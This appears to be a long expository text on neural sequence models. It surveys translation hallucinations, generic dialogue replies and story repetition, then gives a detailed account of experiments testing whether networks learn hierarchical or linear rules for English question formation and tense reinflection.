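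Suppose a model translates a German sentence about a train strike into a fluent English sentence about a hotel. The encoder may have failed to represent the train strike. Or the encoder may have represented it, but the decoder chose a wrong word early on and then relied mostly on its own output instead of the source. Since both failures could produce the same English sentence, an analyst could test for them by forcing the decoder to begin with the first few correct words. If it then completes the translation correctly, the encoder's states probably contained the information it needed. Later work on detecting such errors instead estimates how much the source contributed to each output word.

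### Hallucination in large language models

Large language models seem to hallucinate less often than older models when they translate between widely used languages, but their hallucinations can be harder to notice. Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, measured the hallucination rate on roughly half a million English news sentences. They used ALMA-7B-R, a translator built on the large language model Llama 2, and an automatic detector that compares the meaning of each translation with its source. The detector flagged 0.127% of translations on average, ranging from 0.01% for German to 0.46% for Chinese. Native speakers who checked flagged translations found severe errors in 97% of the Chinese ones and 87% of the German ones. The rate depends heavily on the detector's cutoff. Lowering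 the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the average to 1.07% but makes hallucinations harder to separate from lesser errors.

The encoder-decoder model NLLB-3.3B hallucinated on 1.74% of the same sentences, almost 14 times ALMA's rate. But 93% of its hallucinations were in Chinese. Over the other four languages, its rate was only about 3.6 times ALMA's, so the average overstates the gap between the two models.

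Tang and colleagues also looked for what triggers hallucinations. They found 2,178 English sentences that caused hallucinations when translated into Chinese, but no more than 17 of these did so in any other single language, so the source sentence alone can't explain the errors. Quotation marks significantly raised the risk in Chinese, Czech and Russian, but not in German or Icelandic. Between 58% and 86% of the hallucinations, depending on the language, were repetition loops. Training the model further to prefer good translations to its own hallucinated ones greatly reduced the average hallucination rate, to 0.005%, but didn't explain what had been going wrong inside the model.

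Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report much higher figures in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*. They had four large language models translate about four million English sentences and kept 5,435 confirmed hallucinations. When 17 models translated the source sentences behind these hallucinations, their hallucination rates ranged from 33% to 84%. The sentences were chosen because they had already caused hallucinations, so these rates don't apply to ordinary text. The definition of hallucination also included output in the wrong language, which made up about two thirds of the hallucinations from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models' ranking should be treated with some caution, because two of the three with the lowest rates, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also served as judges.

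Some errors add a single plausible detail. Given "So I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs", one model wrote in Chinese that the speaker had bought the box on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, Vasileva and Sim (2026) report a similar case from commercial translation. An English sentence mentions "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" without naming a country, but the Dutch translation names North Korea. Vasileva and Sim, who work for the translation company Language Weaver, noticed such additions because their quality-checking software had rated some translations too highly. They point out that not every addition is an error, since human translators also add explanations to help the reader.

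The North Korea addition could have come from a memorized passage about that country's missile program, which the model partly reproduced. Alternatively, the model may have inferred which country "its" probably refers to and wrongly included that inference in the translation. Prompting the model to write out its reasoning would not settle which explanation is right, because that text is also generated and may leave out what determined the translation.

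Models still fail blatantly on languages with little training data. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) found that hallucinations were prevalent when large language models translated from Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages, into English. In many cases, a model invented its entire output for a subject area. Many of the hallucinations had religious themes, and a few were built around one key word from the source. In those few, the model seems to have recognized the word and made up the rest. A wholly unrelated sentence doesn't show whether the model extracted anything from the source.

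### Generic replies in dialogue

Early dialogue models had a habit of answering "I don't know" to almost anything. Li and colleagues (2016), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, blamed the rule for choosing a reply. A system that looks for the most probable reply $T$ to a message $S$ favors replies that are common everywhere. They proposed to subtract a share of the reply's general probability:

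$$\text{score}(T) = \log p(T \mid S) - \lambda \log p(T)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose (with invented numbers) that someone asks about a new bridge. "I don't know" has a probability of 0.02 as a reply to this question and 0.01 as a reply in general. "It halved my commute" has a probability of 0.001 here but only 0.00001 in general. The ordinary rule picks "I don't know". With $\lambda = 1$, the new score compares the ratios, which are 2 and 100, and picks the reply about the commute. Li and colleagues found that scoring replies by how closely they are tied to the message made them more diverse and more appropriate.

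The new rule changes how the system selects a reply but leaves the trained dialogue model unchanged. Its success is evidence that the model often associated the message with a more specific reply that the search didn't select. But a model can also give a dull reply because its hidden state has lost the content of the message, and then no selection rule would help much. A user who reads "I don't know" can't tell which cause produced it.

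In *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, Sankar and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent and Transformer models on four collections of conversations. At test time, they altered the history in ten ways, such as removing earlier utterances, reordering them, and shuffling the words inside them. They then measured how much the perplexity of the real human reply increased. If a model relies on the history, damaging it should make the real reply much less probable. For most of the changes, perplexity barely increased.

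The models may never have encoded the order of words and utterances, so that a shuffled history led to nearly the same state as the original. Or they may have encoded the order correctly, but the decoder didn't use it. Part of the explanation may also be that many human replies don't depend on much of the history. For example, "Thanks, that worked" is a reasonable end to a helpdesk chat with the earlier messages in almost any order.

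### The same model trained on translation and on dialogue

Generic replies such as "I don't know" are common in dialogue but would be useless in translation. Hu, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Translation vs. Dialogue*, trained the same model design on both tasks to see what changes inside it. The design used two-layer LSTMs with attention and hidden states of 600 numbers. They used 2.08 million Chinese-English sentence pairs for translation, and English conversations from Twitter and 1.61 million Chinese question-and-answer pairs about films for dialogue.

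Four doctoral students each replied to the same 300 messages, and Hu and colleagues scored the replies against each other with BLEU. They did the same with four human translations of each sentence in a translation test set. The translations scored 42.63 and the replies 8.59. A dialogue model's input therefore gives it far less information about what to write, since the same message can lead to completely different replies.

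To compare attention, they checked how much its weights change from one output word to the next. Let $a_{i,t}$ be the weight on input word $i$ at output word $t$, and let $\bar a_i$ be the average of that weight over all $m$ output words. The measure is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\sum_i a_{i,t}\,\ln\frac{a_{i,t}}{\bar a_i}$$

Take an input and an output of two words each. If all the attention is on the first input word and then all on the second, the averages are 0.5 and 0.5, and the measure is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3 both times, it is zero. These are the averages over 2,000 test sentences for each task:

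| Measure | Translation | Dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in attention between output words | 1.202 | 0.036 |
| Similarity among decoder states | 0.496 | 0.730 |
| Variance of decoder states, per coordinate | 9.13 | 5.73 |

In translation, the attention moved through the source sentence, but in dialogue it stayed on nearly the same few words for the whole reply, and the decoder's states were more alike. This fits Vinyals and Le's finding that attention made no significant difference to their conversational model.

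The dialogue model was also less certain about its output than the translation model throughout. Hu and colleagues measured this with the entropy of the decoder's word probabilities, which is low when the model strongly favors one word. Both models were least certain at the first word, but the gap between them was widest when they had to decide whether to stop. There the dialogue model's entropy reached about 8, equivalent to a choice among 3,000 equally likely words. A translation can end when it has covered the source, but a message gives little indication of how long the reply should be. Hu and colleagues also had to use a beam width of 3 instead of 10 for dialogue, because wider beams tended to produce replies like "I don't know".

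Scattered attention correlated with errors in translation, so an engineer could use it as a warning sign, but in dialogue the correlation was below 0.03. Rare words were a source of errors in both tasks. Hu and colleagues also tried to measure whether the attention vector or the hidden state contributes more to the choice of a word. Derivatives, which estimate the effect of a tiny change in each number, indicated that attention contributed more, especially in dialogue. When they added small random disturbances instead, the hidden state's contribution to dialogue came out larger.

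Since the architecture was the same, the differences must come from the training data, most likely from the variety of possible replies, although the two data sets differ in other ways too. The direction of cause is also unclear. Static attention might limit the model to a few words of the message, making its replies generic. Or the model might have learned to give generic replies because they are safe, and these can be produced without shifting attention much. To find out which, researchers would have to change the attention weights by hand and see whether the replies become more specific.

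### Repetition and incoherence in stories

A story generator is even less constrained than a dialogue model, and it has to stay consistent for longer. Jain and colleagues' model turned picture captions into short stories, and several of the outputs they printed contain errors. For three captions about leaves and flowers, the model wrote a five-sentence story about a trip to a botanical garden in which the sentence "we also saw some lily pads" appears twice. Another set of captions mentioned a bingo night, a girl eating pancakes, actors in historical costume, and people walking through the woods. The model wrote about friends who visited a historical site and "had a map to eat".

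Standard scores didn't capture these problems. Jain and colleagues' phrase-based system scored 3.50 on BLEU and their best neural model scored 1.98, but they considered the neural stories more readable. The phrase-based version of the second story includes the sentence "our reenactors torment was lovely". BLEU measures how much a story's word sequences overlap with those of a human story, and about 41% of the words in the human stories were content words that didn't appear in the captions, so even a model that wrote well could hardly guess them.

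The repeated sentence about lily pads might be a memory problem, where the decoder's state no longer indicates that the sentence has already appeared. But the state could contain that information and the sentence could still be the most probable continuation. The problem would then lie in the search, as it did with the generic text that led Fan and colleagues to draw words at random. *Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?* (See and colleagues, 2019) compared Fan and colleagues' story model with the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early large language model. GPT-2 made more use of the premise, was more sensitive to the order of events, and chose more unusual words. But it was just as repetitive when the search favored the most probable words. Better use of context evidently did not prevent repetition, so the search is a likely cause.

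"A map to eat" is harder to explain. The model may have attended to the caption about the tourists when it generated "map" and to the one about the girl with the pancakes when it generated "eat", combining two captions. Or it may have generated the phrase without using the captions, by stringing together words that often follow each other in its training stories, where people on trips tend to have maps and things to eat. Running the model again without the pancake caption, while keeping the earlier words of the story fixed, would help decide between these explanations.

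The same difficulty arises over a longer distance when a model loses track of a character. For example, a captain might drown in the second paragraph of a story and give orders in the tenth. By then the model may have no usable record of the death, or the record may have too little influence on the next word. The first failure calls for a better way to store information, and the second for a better way to use it. Researchers can look for this record by training a classifier to predict from the hidden states whether the captain is alive.

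## Question formation: testing whether a model learned a hierarchical or a linear rule

A correct output can be as hard to explain as an error. In *Evaluating Syntactic Properties of Seq2seq Output with a Broad Coverage HPSG*, Wei, Pham and colleagues (2018) measured how often a French-to-English translation model writes grammatical English. They used software that tries to build each sentence from the rules of the English Resource Grammar, a handwritten grammar based on the linguistic theory HPSG, with about 35,000 dictionary entries. The model was a recurrent encoder and decoder with attention, trained on about 1.4 million sentence pairs whose English sides the grammar could parse. The software found a parse for 93.2% of the model's translations of 200,000 new sentences.

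Not all of the other 6.8% were errors. The software ran out of time or memory on almost half of them. Wei and colleagues also took 100 short translations for which the software had ruled out every parse, and two annotators judged 35 grammatical. So the model wrote grammatical English most of the time.

It may have done so by learning how English phrases fit together, but it also translated very literally, turning "quel paradoxe !" into "what a paradox !" where the human translator had written "what a paradox this is !". French and English word order are similar enough that a model could often produce a grammatical sentence by following the French closely, with little knowledge of English phrase structure. Both explanations predict a high score on ordinary sentences, so McCoy and colleagues built their experiments on English questions around sentences for which rival rules produce different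 outputs.

### Inductive bias and the poverty of the stimulus

Any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. A learner who sees a blue triangle and hears it called a "blick" could take the word to mean "triangle" or "blue object". An inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to choose one generalization over another when the data fit both. In a neural network it can come from the architecture, the starting weights or the training procedure.

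To turn "The dog in the corner is hungry" into a yes/no question, an English speaker moves the auxiliary verb "is" to the front. A learner could infer a hierarchical rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause and so depends on phrase structure, or a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary and so depends only on word order. The two rules give different results for "The dog that is in the corner is hungry". The hierarchical rule correctly produces "Is the dog that is in the corner hungry?", but the linear rule produces "Is the dog that in the corner is hungry?"

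The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children almost never hear questions that show whether the rule is hierarchical or linear, yet they all learn the hierarchical rule. He concluded that children must be born with a bias toward rules based on structure. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

Experimental evidence supports the claim that children choose the hierarchical rule. Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, describe a study in which Crain and Nakayama gave three- to five-year-olds prompts such as "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy". None of the children moved the first auxiliary out of the relative clause, "who is watching Mickey Mouse", which modifies "boy".

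What children hear is more disputed. In *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, Pullum and Scholz (2002) objected that Chomsky had offered no evidence for his claim that a person might go through "much or all of his life" without meeting a decisive example. They cited a line from William Blake's "The Tyger", "Did He who made the lamb make thee?", which English children may well hear. They also found five decisive examples among the first 500 sentences they checked in the *Wall Street Journal*.

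A financial newspaper is a poor guide to what a three-year-old hears, so Legate and Yang searched recorded conversations with two children, Nina and Adam. In 66,871 adult sentences they found no decisive yes/no questions. They did find 18 questions with words like "where" or "what" that probably count as evidence, such as "Where's the other dolly that was in here?" Fourteen of these were among the 46,499 sentences addressed to Nina, or 0.03%. Legate and Yang compared this with the evidence that English sentences need a subject, which children learn by about the same age. That evidence, sentences with an empty "there" as in "there is a problem", makes up about 1.2% of what children hear, or 40 times as much.

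These counts are strong evidence that decisive questions are rare. The conclusion that they are too rare to learn from is less well supported, because it assumes that children need about the same amount of evidence for any two-way choice they make by the same age. Pullum and Scholz also noticed that if people hardly ever produce these questions, as Chomsky claimed, some adults may have learned the linear rule without anyone finding out. Crain and Nakayama's results make that less likely, since the researchers deliberately got children to produce these questions.

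Researchers can choose every sentence in a network's training data, though they can't control everything a child hears. They can leave out the questions for which the hierarchical and linear rules give different results, then test the network on those questions to see which rule it follows.

### Two rules for the same training data

McCoy and colleagues ran this test in 2020 with the question (QUEST) and repetition (DECL) tasks described earlier. They generated the sentences from a small grammar. Its vocabulary has 75 words according to the preprint and 68 according to the journal version.

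They called the hierarchical rule MOVE-MAIN and the linear one MOVE-FIRST. Take the statement "your zebras that don't dance do chuckle". Its phrase structure, in brackets, is

[ your zebras [ that don't dance ] ] [ do chuckle ]

MOVE-MAIN moves the auxiliary of the main clause's verb, "chuckle", to the front, which gives "do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?" MOVE-FIRST moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, "don't", which gives "don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?" This second question is ungrammatical and puts the "not" in the wrong clause.

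The training set contained no question that could separate the two rules:

| Statement | Correct question | Question in the training set? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the yaks do see my newt by the zebra | do the yaks see my newt by the zebra ? | Yes |
| the yaks do see my newt who does sleep | do the yaks see my newt who does sleep ? | Yes |
| the yaks who don't sleep do see my newt | do the yaks who don't sleep see my newt ? | No |

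In the first two rows, the main auxiliary is also the first auxiliary. Only a relative clause on the subject puts another auxiliary before the main one, and McCoy and colleagues withheld all questions of that type from training. They kept the corresponding statements, marked with DECL. Without those statements, a model could reasonably have learned that subjects never have relative clauses, and its output on the withheld questions would have revealed little about which rule it had learned for forming questions.

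The grammar also prevents a model from learning some shortcuts. Always moving the third word would fail, because the main auxiliary is third in "the yaks do see my newt" but sixth in "the yaks by the zebra do see my newt". Always moving the last auxiliary would also fail, because the question in the second row moves "do" and leaves "does" in place.

### Scoring only the first word

After training, the models received a generalization set of 10,000 questions of the withheld type. The share of questions a model gets entirely right is a poor measure of which rule it learned, because most models rarely produced the exact sentence that either rule predicts. They left off the end of the sentence or replaced words with similar ones, errors unrelated to the choice of rule.

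McCoy and colleagues therefore scored only the first word. Given the zebra statement, a model that follows MOVE-MAIN starts with "do" and one that follows MOVE-FIRST starts with "don't". Most models produced one of the two predicted first words more than 98% of the time, so a first-word accuracy near zero indicates consistent use of MOVE-FIRST rather than random output.

The score works only if the two auxiliaries differ, so the researchers excluded sentences such as "the yaks who do sleep do giggle". They also excluded sentences that pair a singular auxiliary with a plural one, such as "the walruses that the newt does confuse do giggle". A model could pick "do" there because "walruses" is plural, without identifying which clause either auxiliary belongs to.

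First-word accuracy can overstate a model's success, though. The measure comes from an earlier version of the experiment, which McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) reported in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, using a 66-word vocabulary and 120,000 training sentences. They analyzed the complete questions from their most successful design, a GRU with attention. In 48% of its outputs, the model put the second auxiliary, normally the main one, at the front. MOVE-MAIN also requires removing that auxiliary from its old position, but the model got both steps right in only 3% of all outputs. In another 21% it removed nothing, as in "could his newt who can giggle could swim", and in the remaining 24% it removed the first auxiliary instead, as in "could his newt who giggle could swim".

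English-speaking children often make the doubling error, but Crain and Nakayama never observed a child making the other error, which fits neither rule. High first-word accuracy therefore shows that a model tends to select the main auxiliary, not that it has learned how to form the question.

### Recurrent units and attention

In 2018, McCoy and colleagues trained each of six designs on two versions of the language. One used auxiliaries such as "can" and "will", which are the same for singular and plural subjects. The other used "do", "does" and their negatives, which must agree with the subject and so give an extra clue to phrase structure. Only the GRU with attention strongly favored the main auxiliary, but all six designs chose it more often in the version with agreement. The researchers concluded that a learner can apparently acquire the hierarchical rule without a built-in constraint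 and without decisive examples.

For the 2020 study they combined three recurrent units with three types of attention, and trained each combination 100 times. The encoder and decoder were otherwise the same. These are the median first-word accuracies on the generalization set:

| Recurrent unit | No attention | Location-based attention | Content-based attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SRN | not informative | 0.43 | 0.64 |
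| GRU | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| LSTM | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The SRN without attention failed even on ordinary test sentences because it kept confusing words with the same part of speech. The other eight combinations got between 77% and 100% of the ordinary sentences exactly right, so these scores alone would not have shown that the models followed different rules.

This pattern would be hard to predict from descriptions of the parts. Location-based attention, which ignores the content of the encoder's states, made a GRU favor the main auxiliary, but an SRN needed content-based attention to do the same. The LSTM followed MOVE-FIRST with any type of attention or none.

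The difference between GRUs and LSTMs might come from the LSTM's ability to count without limit, because a network that counts easily may find linear rules easier to learn. To test this, McCoy and colleagues built an LSTM whose cell state is bounded like a GRU's state:

$$c_t = k_t * c_{t-1} + (1 - k_t) * g_t, \qquad k_t = \frac{f_t}{f_t + i_t}$$

The two weights now add to 1. If the old cell state is 0.5 and the gates and candidate are all 1, the standard LSTM's new cell state is 1.5, while the modified LSTM's is 0.75 and can never exceed 1. They also made the opposite change to a GRU, giving it a separate gate for new information so that its state could grow.

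With location-based attention, bounding the LSTM raised its accuracy from 0.05 to 0.43, and removing the bound from the GRU lowered its accuracy from 0.78 to 0.54. Both changes were in the expected direction, but the bounded LSTM still started with the wrong auxiliary more than half the time, and the standard GRU without attention scored 0.01 although its state is bounded. Removing the bound also raised the GRU's accuracy on ordinary sentences from 0.77 to 0.99, so the change affected more than the choice of rule. The ability to count probably explains part of these results, and the rest is unknown.

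Results varied widely between runs, which the medians don't show. Networks of the same design differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples, yet the accuracy of SRNs with content-based attention ranged from 0.17 to 0.90. A researcher who trained only one network could have concluded that the design favors either rule. In the 2018 experiments, most LSTMs with attention chose the first auxiliary, but one chose the main auxiliary almost every time. The learning rate and hidden state size also seemed to matter, but McCoy and colleagues found no systematic way to interpret their effects.

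### Networks built like trees

A more direct way to get a hierarchical bias is to build phrase structure into the network. McCoy and colleagues first tried the Ordered Neurons LSTM, which receives no parses. It ranks the numbers in its cell state so that those at one end never change more than those at the other. The slower-changing numbers can store information about a long phrase while the faster ones store information about the words inside it, which amounts to an implicit tree. The network got 93% of ordinary sentences right but started with the main auxiliary in only 5% of the withheld questions. The design evidently did not give it the hierarchical bias its inventors intended.

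The other tree models received the correct parse of each sentence. For "my yak does giggle", the tree encoder combines the vectors for "my" and "yak" into one and does the same for "does" and "giggle". It then combines the two results into one vector for the clause. The tree decoder works in the opposite direction. It splits a vector in two, splits each half again where the tree branches, and outputs a word at the end of each branch.

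In the zebra statement, information about "do" passes through two such combinations to reach the vector for the clause, while information about "don't" passes through at least four. This may be why the main auxiliary is easier to use in a tree, just as the first auxiliary is easy to find in a string.

McCoy and colleagues tried trees in the encoder, the decoder and both, using GRU units without attention:

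| Where the model used trees | Main auxiliary first in withheld questions | Ordinary sentences fully correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decoder only | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Encoder only | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Encoder and decoder | 0.99 | 0.96 |

A tree in the encoder alone was not enough for a model to learn the hierarchical rule, which fits other evidence that the decoder shapes what the encoder represents. The model with only a tree decoder often chose the main auxiliary, but it never learned the basic task, again because it confused words of the same type. McCoy and colleagues could not explain why.

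The fully tree-based model, Tree/Tree, also produced 69% of the withheld questions entirely correctly. Every other model was close to 0%, including those with high first-word accuracy. A fully correct question is much better evidence for MOVE-MAIN than a correct first word, because the model must remove the right auxiliary as well as choose it.

### A second task that overturned the apparent successes

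Before the second experiment, the GRU with location-based attention seemed to be a sequential network with a hierarchical bias. But it might have used the main auxiliary for a reason specific to questions, such as which short word sequences are common in them. A model with a general hierarchical bias should also learn a hierarchical rule on a different task.

In the second task, tense reinflection, the model receives a sentence in the past tense and either repeats it or changes it to the present, depending on the last input symbol. For example, it might have to change "my yak swam" to "my yak swims". English past-tense verbs have the same form for singular and plural, so the model has to use the rest of the sentence to work out whether the present-tense verb should be singular or plural.

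Again, two rules fit the training data. AGREE-SUBJECT makes the verb agree with its subject, and AGREE-RECENT makes it agree with the nearest noun before it. Given "my zebra by the yaks swam", AGREE-SUBJECT produces "swims" because the subject is "zebra", but AGREE-RECENT produces "swim" because the nearest noun is "yaks". McCoy and colleagues withheld all present-tense examples where the rules differ, then tested how often the models produced the correct form of the main verb.

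| Model | Question formation | Tense reinflection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SRN, content-based attention | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| GRU, location-based attention | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| GRU, no attention | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| LSTM, no attention | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Ordered Neurons LSTM | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Tree/Tree | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The two sequential designs that had favored MOVE-MAIN now followed the linear rule, AGREE-RECENT, every time in the median run. All the models usually produced the right verb and made mistakes only in its ending, so the low scores reflect that rule rather than a general failure to do the task. Only Tree/Tree chose the hierarchical rule on both tasks.

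This weakens the more optimistic reading of the 2018 result. The GRU with attention favored the main auxiliary in questions, but not because of a general preference for rules about phrase structure. McCoy and colleagues wrote that they didn't know what bias was responsible.

The experiment does not rule out a weak hierarchical bias. In "my zebra by the yaks swam", the misleading noun is right next to the verb, which may make the linear rule especially easy to learn. A weak bias might be enough to produce the hierarchical rule on questions but not on this second task. However, a bias that is overridden so completely on the second task would not explain how people learn a whole language, and a developer could not rely on it.

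### What the control experiments rule out

McCoy and colleagues tested whether the tree-based model can compute only hierarchical rules, which would make its success trivial. They trained networks on data that fit only one of the two rules. One training set included questions formed by MOVE-MAIN from statements with a relative clause on the subject, and another used MOVE-FIRST on such statements. Both the sequential GRU and Tree/Tree learned either rule and got the first word right 100% of the time. With similarly unambiguous data for tense, the sequential GRU scored 91% and Tree/Tree 99% on either rule. Each architecture can therefore implement both kinds of rule, and the earlier difference came from which rule a network adopts when the data fit both.

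Tree/Tree also had an unfair advantage, because it received parses and the sequential models did not. The next experiments separated the effect of the information in the parses from the effect of the tree-shaped computation. McCoy and colleagues gave the sequential GRU the same information as brackets in the text, so that "my yak does giggle" became "[ [ my yak ] [ does giggle ] ]". They also retrained Tree/Tree with trees that always branch to the right, regardless of grammar. Such a tree combines "does" with "giggle", then "yak" with the result, then "my" with that, so no part of the tree corresponds to the subject "my yak".

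| Model | Question formation | Tense reinflection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sequential GRU, no parses | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Sequential GRU, parses as brackets | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Tree/Tree, right-branching trees | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Tree/Tree, correct trees | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The right-branching trees show that not every tree-shaped network generalizes hierarchically. The brackets make it unlikely that parse information is enough by itself, but this result is less clear. Brackets helped noticeably with questions, but they also made the sentences much longer and harder to learn from. McCoy and colleagues had to let these models go longer without improvement before stopping training. A network with a better memory for long inputs might have made more use of the brackets.

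The last experiments addressed a common reply to Chomsky. Children learn a whole language at once, so clear evidence about one construction might teach them that the language is hierarchical, and they could apply this to questions. McCoy and colleagues trained a GRU without attention on both tasks together, with decisive examples for one task and ambiguous data for the other:

| Training | Questions ambiguous, tense decisive | Tense ambiguous, questions decisive |
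| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguous task alone | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Both tasks | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Both tasks, auxiliaries in every sentence | 0.01 | 0.99 |

There was little transfer at first, possibly because the question sentences contained auxiliaries ("does giggle") and the tense sentences did not ("giggles"). When McCoy and colleagues added auxiliaries to the tense sentences, accuracy on tense rose to 0.99, which looks like a clear case of a network transferring a hierarchical rule from one construction to another.

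McCoy and colleagues' more mundane explanation is that the network could have learned the agreement pattern from statements in the question data, without learning anything from the questions. The network has to repeat these statements, which include "my zebras by the yak do read". Once the tense sentences also have auxiliaries, changing "my zebras by the yak did read" to the present requires the same output. The tense data contain nothing comparable to help with the withheld questions, and accuracy on those stayed at 0.01. The experiment therefore provides no good evidence that networks transfer a preference for hierarchy between constructions, though it tested only two constructions, a small part of what a child learns.

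### Limits of the evidence

McCoy and colleagues concluded in 2020 that a learner may need built-in syntactic structure to generalize about syntax as humans do, at least if it learns only from text. Their evidence is strong for small recurrent networks trained on their two tasks, but the general claim depends on how well those experiments represent real language learning.

The language is tiny and very regular. In the 2018 grammar, for example, a noun can have only one modifier, and a relative clause can't contain another. Children also hear intonation and see what people are talking about, which might help them find phrases. In *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023), Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues made the training data more realistic by using transcripts of speech to children instead of artificial sentences. McCoy and colleagues also acknowledged that people may be more inclined than networks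 to apply one principle across many constructions.

The successful model depended on correct parses, which children don't receive. McCoy and colleagues suggested that children might have an innate tendency to work out parses from meaning or from the rhythm of speech, and might do this before they learn to form questions. The parses may also have revealed part of the answer, because Tree/Tree received parses of the output sentences as well as the input. The parse of a correct question includes an auxiliary inside the relative clause, where MOVE-FIRST would leave none.

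Comparing only two rules is a simplification. Legate and Yang point out that countless rules fit the ordinary examples, including absurd ones such as moving the auxiliary whose position in the sentence is a prime number. A more plausible alternative to MOVE-MAIN in the artificial language is to move the second auxiliary if "who" or "that" comes before the first auxiliary, and otherwise move the first. Every relative clause in the 2018 grammar contains exactly one auxiliary, so this rule always selects the main auxiliary without using phrase structure. A model that followed it would get a perfect first-word score.

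A sentence with one relative clause inside another would expose such a model. In "the newts that the yak who does sleep doesn't see do giggle", the rival rule moves "doesn't", while MOVE-MAIN moves "do". But a network could also fail here because the sentence is long and unlike anything in its training data, so a wrong answer would be hard to interpret.

When a model moves the wrong auxiliary, its output also doesn't show whether it failed to encode which auxiliary was the main one or encoded this but didn't use it. McCoy and colleagues tested this in 2018 by training simple classifiers to identify the main auxiliary from the encoder's final state. The classifiers did well for all the GRUs and LSTMs, including designs that nearly always moved the first auxiliary, so those networks had the information needed for MOVE-MAIN but followed the other rule.

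The classifiers could identify the main auxiliary from the final state of the GRU with attention, but they did poorly at identifying the fourth word of the sentence or the subject noun. They could identify both from the final states of the other GRUs and LSTMs. McCoy and colleagues suggested that the GRU with attention chose the main auxiliary because it ignored linear information. However, a decoder with attention can also use the encoder's earlier states, so a word missing from the final state may still be available to the model. To find out whether the missing information matters, a researcher would have to add it to the final state and see whether the network switches to the first auxiliary.

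## What makes a model prefer hierarchical rules: architecture, data and training

McCoy and colleagues' results suggested that a model needs built-in tree structure to generalize as humans do. Later researchers kept the tasks but changed the architecture, the length of training, the words a model had to predict, and the sentences it learned from. Several of them trained models that learned hierarchical rules without being given any parses.

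### Transformers that learn linear rules

In *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, Petty and Frank (2021) repeated McCoy and colleagues' test with three-layer encoder-decoder Transformers, trained from ten different random seeds. The models got at least 95% of ordinary sentences entirely right, but on the withheld questions their median first-word accuracy was 0.03%, the lowest of any design in the study, with almost no variation between runs. A GRU with one type of attention reached 32.9%.

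Petty and Frank also added new tasks. In one, the model inserts "not" into a sentence, turning "The bird will sing" into "The bird will not sing". The training data had no examples of negating a sentence that starts with another clause, such as "Because the cat will swim the bird will sing". On such sentences, both Transformers and recurrent networks put "not" in the first clause instead of the main one. In another task, the model had to identify who "himself" refers to in "The boy by the king sees himself". Transformers usually picked the king, the nearest noun, while LSTMs without attention correctly picked the boy in a median of 65.8% of cases.

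Petty and Frank concluded that the grammatical skill of large Transformers comes from their training data and not from their architecture. However, they tested only one size of Transformer, stopped training early, and trained the models to predict only the output sentence. Other researchers found that each of these choices can affect which rule a model learns.

### Training past the usual stopping point

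Researchers often use early stopping, which ends training when accuracy on ordinary held-out sentences no longer improves. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) continued past that point, training for 300,000 steps. They used Transformers without a separate encoder, trained as language models on the statement and question together. With the best number of layers, average first-word accuracy on the withheld questions rose from under 40% at the early stopping point to between 80% and 90%. On the tense task, it rose from under 50% to just under 80%.

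They called this structural grokking, after "grokking", an earlier term for when a network begins to generalize long after it has fitted its training data. The training loss had been flat since about step 10,000. On the training questions, MOVE-MAIN and MOVE-FIRST give the same output, so neither the loss nor ordinary accuracy shows when a model switches from one to the other.

Depth also affected whether models learned the hierarchical rule. Murty and colleagues trained models with 2 to 10 layers and counted how many of ten seeds ever passed 80% accuracy on the withheld sentences. Most seeds did at intermediate depths, but few or none did when the model was very shallow or very deep. So if Transformers of a single depth fail after early stopping, that is weak evidence that Transformers lack a hierarchical bias.

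To find out what distinguishes the successful depths, Murty and colleagues measured tree-structuredness, or how closely a network's computation resembles that of a tree-shaped network. In a tree-shaped network, the vector for the phrase "my walrus" depends only on those two words, while in a Transformer it can also depend on other words in the sentence. For a sentence $S$ and a tree $T$, they add up the distance between each phrase's vector in the sentence, $v_p^S$, and its vector without context, $\tilde v_p$:

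$$\text{SCI}(S,T) = \sum_{p \in T} d(v_p^S, \tilde v_p)$$

The method then searches for the tree with the smallest total. The score is the average total over possible trees minus the total for the best tree. For example, if the average is 3.0 and the best tree's total is 1.2, the score is 1.8. A score near zero means no tree describes the computation much better than any other.

Murty and colleagues found that tree-structuredness rose during training at every depth they measured and was highest at the depth that generalized best. Weight size and attention concentration did not predict which depth that would be. The best-fitting trees also grew closer to the correct parses in all the models, including those that failed on the withheld sentences. A network can therefore develop roughly the right tree structure and still follow the linear rule. This evidence is only a correlation over three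 depths per task. The researchers didn't change a network's tree-structuredness to see whether its rule changed too.

### Predicting the statement as well as the question

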